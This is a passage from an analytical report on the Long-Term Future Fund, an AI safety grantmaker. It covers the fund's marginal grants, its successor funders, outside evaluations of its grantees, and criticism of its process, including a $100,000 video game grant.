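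| $10 million | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research | $40,000 |

In August 2023 the threshold fell between the second and third rows, so extra money funded something like the machine learning graduate's nine months. Before November 2022 the threshold was low enough to include the fourth row. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the higher threshold the fund set at the end of that year. A donation probably did more good after the FTX collapse than before, because the fund had previously been paying for weaker projects as well.

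Zhang also described a common type of borderline applicant. A recent graduate of a top university wants 6 to 12 months to work on an idea that a well-known mentor likes but the fund's managers don't find very exciting. The value of an extra dollar depends a lot on whether the mentor or the managers are right.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised examples of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which were which. They included $60,000 for six months of research on detecting deception in language models, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends turning parts of a language model into readable computer programs. Both applicants had already published at major machine learning conferences. If the examples are representative, people near the bar in 2024 were often capable researchers rather than beginners. The grants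 were also fairly expensive, averaging about $63,000.

### Who funds this work now

The LTFF's official successor is the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in August 2026 with about $1 million in seed money. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, and its grants are typically below $150,000. The seed money would pay for about 27 grants at the LTFF's old average of $37,000. But EA Funds now thinks the field lacks organisations more than people, so a researcher who only wants another six months of funding may be a lower priority. It also warned that replies would be slow at first. As of 1 November 2026, the public database listed no grants from the new fund, but it didn't yet cover the months since the fund's launch.

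Lightcone Commons, the platform run by Habryka's team, is much bigger. Evaluators rank projects, donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to what each is giving. It accepts applications from individuals and imported recent LTFF applications for its first round. The LTFF and the ARM Fund each planned to give about $2 million to that round.

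By mid-November the first round's grants were final and the platform had published a report on them. The platform had expected to distribute about $45 million, more than the LTFF paid out in its lifetime. If even 10% of that goes to individuals, it will come close to the $5 million to $6 million a year that the LTFF used to give in total. Manifund's bulletin names only one recipient, the company Manifold Markets, which said it would get $275,000. The team behind the platform also runs a small fund for research on *corrigibility*, or keeping AI systems willing to accept correction. In its first round, that fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

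The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) is less clearly a replacement. Some former LTFF managers plan to keep making grants through it, but it doesn't accept applications and only funds opportunities it finds itself. Manifund found no new grants announced on the ARM Fund's website, apart from the fund's contribution to Lightcone Commons.

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that took over Coefficient Giving's career programme in September 2026, is the clearest alternative to the LTFF for many applicants. By November it had made 95 career transition grants worth $5.65 million, an average of about $59,000, and 1,181 smaller grants averaging about $3,000. It decides on career grant applications in 12 days on average. But these grants are for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, and its quick grants for other work are capped at $20,000.

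A researcher who is already in the field and needs another six months of funding would probably do better with Manifund, which had given $7.05 million to about 167 projects in 2026 by the start of November. Demand for small grants still exceeds the money available. grantmaking.ai, a $1 million round that Manifund hosted this year, drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round.

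## What evaluators and critics concluded

Few outsiders have checked what LTFF grantees did with their money. The most systematic attempt covered 23 grants from the first two rounds under Habryka's team. Most other reviews and complaints were about problems with process, such as thin records, slow replies and grants to people the managers already knew. A fund can have all of these faults and still pick good projects, so following up on its grants would be a better way to judge its influence.

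### What became of 23 early grants

Nuño Sempere's 2021 review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, covered the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. By then, grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere sorted 23 grants, worth $803,650, into five groups.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $30,000 |
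| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,000 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $27,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $37,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Those grants made up a smaller share of the money, about 41%, because the six grants Sempere could find little about were larger than average. Excluding those six, the success rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%.

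Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found this intuitively disappointing, but thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. It isn't clear where the range comes from. If only grants that beat expectations count as successes, the rate is 26% across all 23 grants, or 35% across the 17 with enough information. Including grants that met expectations raises it to at least 48%.

Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The success rate for all 28 grants would be 39% if those five and the six unclear grants all failed, and 79% if they all succeeded, so the review doesn't show whether most of the grants worked.

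The unclear grants probably weren't all failures. Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere gave some of the fund's managers a version that assessed every grant, but published only two of the assessments, for fear of hurting people who had taken reasonable risks. Readers therefore can't check most of the ratings.

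A grant could also count as a success in this review without any evidence that it had helped AI safety, because Sempere asked whether each grantee had achieved the grant's stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. For example, Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He told Sempere that the grant kept Kocherga running until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved its events online, with 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

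The categories don't measure the size of a success either, which makes them seriously flawed for judging a fund that hopes for a few big ones. Suppose a fund makes ten grants of $40,000. If one does $4 million worth of good and the rest achieve nothing, the success rate is 10%, but the grants do ten times as much good as they cost. If nine do $50,000 worth of good each and the tenth achieves nothing, the success rate is 90%, but the total is $450,000, barely more than the $400,000 spent. Readers of the review drew opposite conclusions from it. One thought the results were so good that the fund must be taking too few risks.

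Sempere's most useful finding may be that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. This makes sense, but it raises doubts about the fund's counterfactual impact, because other funders are also most likely to notice people with a track record.

The review is a poor guide to the fund's later years. The 23 grants it covers are about 3% of the fund's lifetime total, and only one paid for someone to learn new skills, a type of grant that later became common.

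### Donors' reviews and the quality of research

Some donors assessed the fund's recommendations themselves. After the April 2019 round, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that, without the LTFF, individual donors and large funders would have missed 20 of the 23 recommendations, worth 73% of the money. But the commenter simply excluded the three best-established organisations (MIRI, Ought and the Center for Applied Rationality) and assumed that nobody else would have found the rest. The 20 therefore included AI Safety Camp, even though another CEA programme had considered funding it.

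The same commenter made a more cautious estimate by also removing four recommendations that other readers thought were too risky or poorly justified, which left 16 recommendations and 58% of the money. One of the four was $28,000 to give printed copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction to medallists in mathematics competitions. The lower figure measures how controversial the grants were, and it doesn't make the assumption about other funders any more likely to be true.

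Larks, a pseudonymous forum user who reviewed AI safety research for donors each year, made a related complaint about the LTFF's grants to large organisations. Many donors gave to the fund to reach small projects they couldn't find themselves, so they would probably have to treat these grants as a mild "tax". One donor replied that they wouldn't mind if the managers thought an established organisation could use the money best. The complaint applies mostly to the early rounds, since the fund later gave most of its grants to individuals.

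Larks also thought that a lot of AI safety research was low quality, and that peer review was very bad at filtering it out. Many papers, for instance, amounted to suggesting that machine learning systems should just learn ethics. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* argues that funders should look for "depth", meaning technical work that really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI systems. Depth is very hard to assess quickly.

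If this is right, a larger field isn't a benefit in itself. The LTFF could have helped hundreds of people start doing research without bringing the field much closer to solving its main problems. Counting papers or new researchers wouldn't show how much the grants helped solve those problems, and neither would Sempere's ratings, because a grantee can deliver what they promised and still add little.

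Some grants may do harm. In a 2023 discussion of the fund, Parikh said that quite a few grants that looked borderline to some people looked "pretty negative" to others, particularly more experienced managers. This risk matters most for the weaker projects the fund accepted when money was plentiful.

On the other hand, researchers who go on to do deep work start without a track record, and funders are bad at spotting them in advance. Habryka, for example, had early doubts about Alex Turner's research. Funding many people may be a reasonable way to find a few who do deep work, if somebody eventually checks whether it found them.

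### Giving What We Can's top rating

Giving What We Can recommends charities and funds to donors, and it assesses the organisations whose judgement it relies on. Its *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* gave the LTFF a top rating for reducing global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics. Giving What We Can chose this rating because the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use a lot more money, and donors had no clearly better option.

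These are good reasons to donate, but none is a finding about what grantees achieved. The last reason is also weaker than it sounds, because Giving What We Can had assessed only one other fund in the area, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Giving What We Can spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence.

Giving What We Can thought the LTFF should reply to applicants faster and keep more, better and more varied records of its reasons for making grants. It thought both problems arose mainly because the fund had struggled to keep up with a surge in applications. The poor records matter more for judging the fund's influence, because if managers write down very little, nobody can later tell whether a grant went better or worse than planned. Sempere could compare results with expectations partly because the managers had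 written long explanations in 2018 and 2019.

Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to rank the LTFF above or below Longview's fund, so it split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) explained that Longview made fewer and larger grants than the LTFF, spent more time on each, and had less room to improve its process. But money given to the LTFF was generally more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would fund, while money given to Longview's fund was more likely to replace money from Open Philanthropy or from the wealthy donors Longview advised.

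This favourable judgement is probably the closest thing to an outside assessment of the LTFF's counterfactual impact, though Townsend gave no figures for it. Townsend had also suspected that some of the LTFF's smaller grants might do more good per dollar than Longview's typical grant, but no longer thought so after examining both funds.

Giving What We Can wasn't a fully independent judge. It had set up Longview's fund in 2022 and written the fund's public reports. In 2023, it and EA Funds were part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. It acknowledged conflicts of interest, limited expertise in the area and limited access to information.

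Giving What We Can (2025) listed re-evaluating the LTFF among its next priorities, but the re-evaluation never took place. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* still listed the 2023 report as the latest, and then both the LTFF and Longview's fund announced they were closing. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), its researchers approached eight organisations or funds for evaluation in 2026, and only a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready.

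The LTFF kept its top rating for nearly three years based on roughly ten days of evaluation work. Giving What We Can decided not to extend the rating to the Transformative AI Fund, because that fund has a new team and a different scope. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

### The $100,000 video game

In 2024, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticised the LTFF's July 2022 grant of $100,000 to Lone Pine Games. The grant was to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Almost two years after the grant, the critic could find no mention of the game online apart from the fund's own listing. The company had released one earlier game, a city-building simulator that it had since stopped developing.

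The critic pointed out that $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for around 4,000 cataract operations. Donors can reasonably consider this before choosing a fund. But people had given the managers this money to improve the long-run future, so it is fairer to judge them by comparing the grant with other projects the LTFF could have funded in July 2022.

Habryka, who had assessed the application, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said it probably wouldn't get funded today. In mid-2022, so much money was available that good opportunities were extremely hard to find. Habryka also argued that most early-stage projects produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates.

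The point about risk is only partly convincing. As one commenter noted, it explains why a finished game might have no effect, but people paid to make something should usually manage to make it. Habryka's point about salaries also counts against the grant. If the money could buy only a few months of work, the fund had reason to doubt that it would cover both making and marketing a game.

Even a finished game might not have achieved much. Commenters discussed an existing game about an AI that makes paperclips, which had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter did not know of anyone who had gone into technical AI safety because of it. Another knew several people who had come across safety ideas through the game, and thought this alone was probably worth more than $100,000.

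Parikh's replies were mostly about accountability. Grantees had to send progress reports every six months, but the fund hadn't split this grant into stages that depended on results. Parikh said the fund would probably do so for a similar grant now, although agreeing on the conditions could easily double the time needed to assess an application. Parikh believed the developer had put in the promised hours, so this looks like a failed project rather than a misuse of funds. Parikh was also reluctant to demand money back for poor progress unless both sides had agreed beforehand what good progress meant.

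The critic claimed to have found many other cases, some of them worse, but didn't list them. Parikh asked for a list to compare with the fund's internal reports. Without that list, the example shows very little about the fund as a whole, because the grant was about 0.3% of the LTFF's lifetime spending and the critic picked it after looking through the database and noticing poor results.

The critic's call for a systematic follow-up was much stronger. Another commenter had found in 2022 that EA Funds had received roughly $50 million without publishing any assessments of completed grants. That commenter only learned of Sempere's outside review during the 2024 discussion. Parikh agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of past grants. The fund had commissioned some such work but was unhappy with the results, and Parikh thought it should prioritize finding a better solution over the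 following six months. When EA Funds announced the closure two years later, it didn't include an evaluation.

This was partly a choice about how to spend money. Habryka warned donors not to expect the kind of analysis they get from GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for detailed cost-effectiveness estimates in global health. Another manager noted that GiveWell's average grant was more than 100 times the size of the LTFF's. That is a good reason not to spend weeks investigating a $40,000 application, but a fund could still check a random sample of grants afterwards. One commenter thought spending 2 to 8% of the budget on this would be reasonable. Even 2% of the LTFF's lifetime spending would have been $700,000, enough for a far more thorough review than Sempere's quick searches.

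### Asya Bergal's assessment and the managers' networks

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which Asya Bergal wrote on stepping down as chair in 2023, is the most informative assessment from inside the fund. Bergal's best guess was that the fund had been "pretty (positively) impactful". Bergal noted that it was one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals, and the only one that would consider any kind of project at any time.

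Bergal named seven public grantees that stood out: Miles, Krueger, MATS, Manifold Markets, the forecasting tournament on existential risk, the podcast AXRP and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. You'd expect a short list like this from hits-based giving, but Bergal didn't estimate what any of the seven had achieved or whether someone else would have funded them.

The LTFF may also have influenced AI safety by changing how Open Philanthropy made grants. Bergal worked at both, and running the LTFF led Bergal to push colleagues at Open Philanthropy to make grants faster, simplify their procedures and look into some areas sooner. If Bergal's experience at the LTFF made Open Philanthropy's $336 million of AI safety spending up to 2024 even 1% more useful, the gain would be worth about $3.4 million, or a tenth of everything the LTFF gave away. The only evidence of this influence is Bergal's own account,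 which doesn't estimate how much changed.

Most of Bergal's criticisms were about applicants' experience, and Bergal had no particular reason to think that the quality of grants had fallen. But Bergal also thought the fund's culture had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", with much less discussion between managers. That could affect quality, because managers who don't discuss each other's grants are less likely to catch mistakes.

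Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, wrote in a reply to Bergal's reflections that it easily found people within the effective altruism and rationalist communities but was much less likely to notice promising candidates outside them. Kagan left because of other commitments, and didn't return partly because of doubts about giving money mainly within existing social circles with relatively little supervision.

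This criticism concerns process, and Kagan gave no figures on how outsiders fared, but it bears on the fund's influence. Kagan also said that managers often relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant, especially when a new organisation wanted a lot of money. Applicants it liked had a better chance of getting money from Open Philanthropy instead, so funding them probably changed less than the fund's grants to unknown people.

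Kagan proposed hiring managers with more time and less expertise. Bergal doubted that this would work, having found that weaker evaluators sometimes wanted to reject very good applications or missed serious problems, which meant Bergal had to read the whole application to check. A larger and less expert team might have found more outsiders, but also made more bad grants. The fund never tested this on a large scale, so it's hard to say which effect would have been bigger.

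Similar worries about conflicts of interest came up when the fund closed. Habryka and Parikh were to help decide who got the money that EA Funds sent through Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its 5% fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict, which would save about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million that the LTFF planned to contribute.

A commenter welcomed this but said fees were the smaller problem. In such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which could bias the choices even if nobody earns a fee. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

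However, a grant involving close connections isn't necessarily bad. The first grant to what became MATS was one of the fund's most successful, and it supported a programme that involved a recent LTFF manager.
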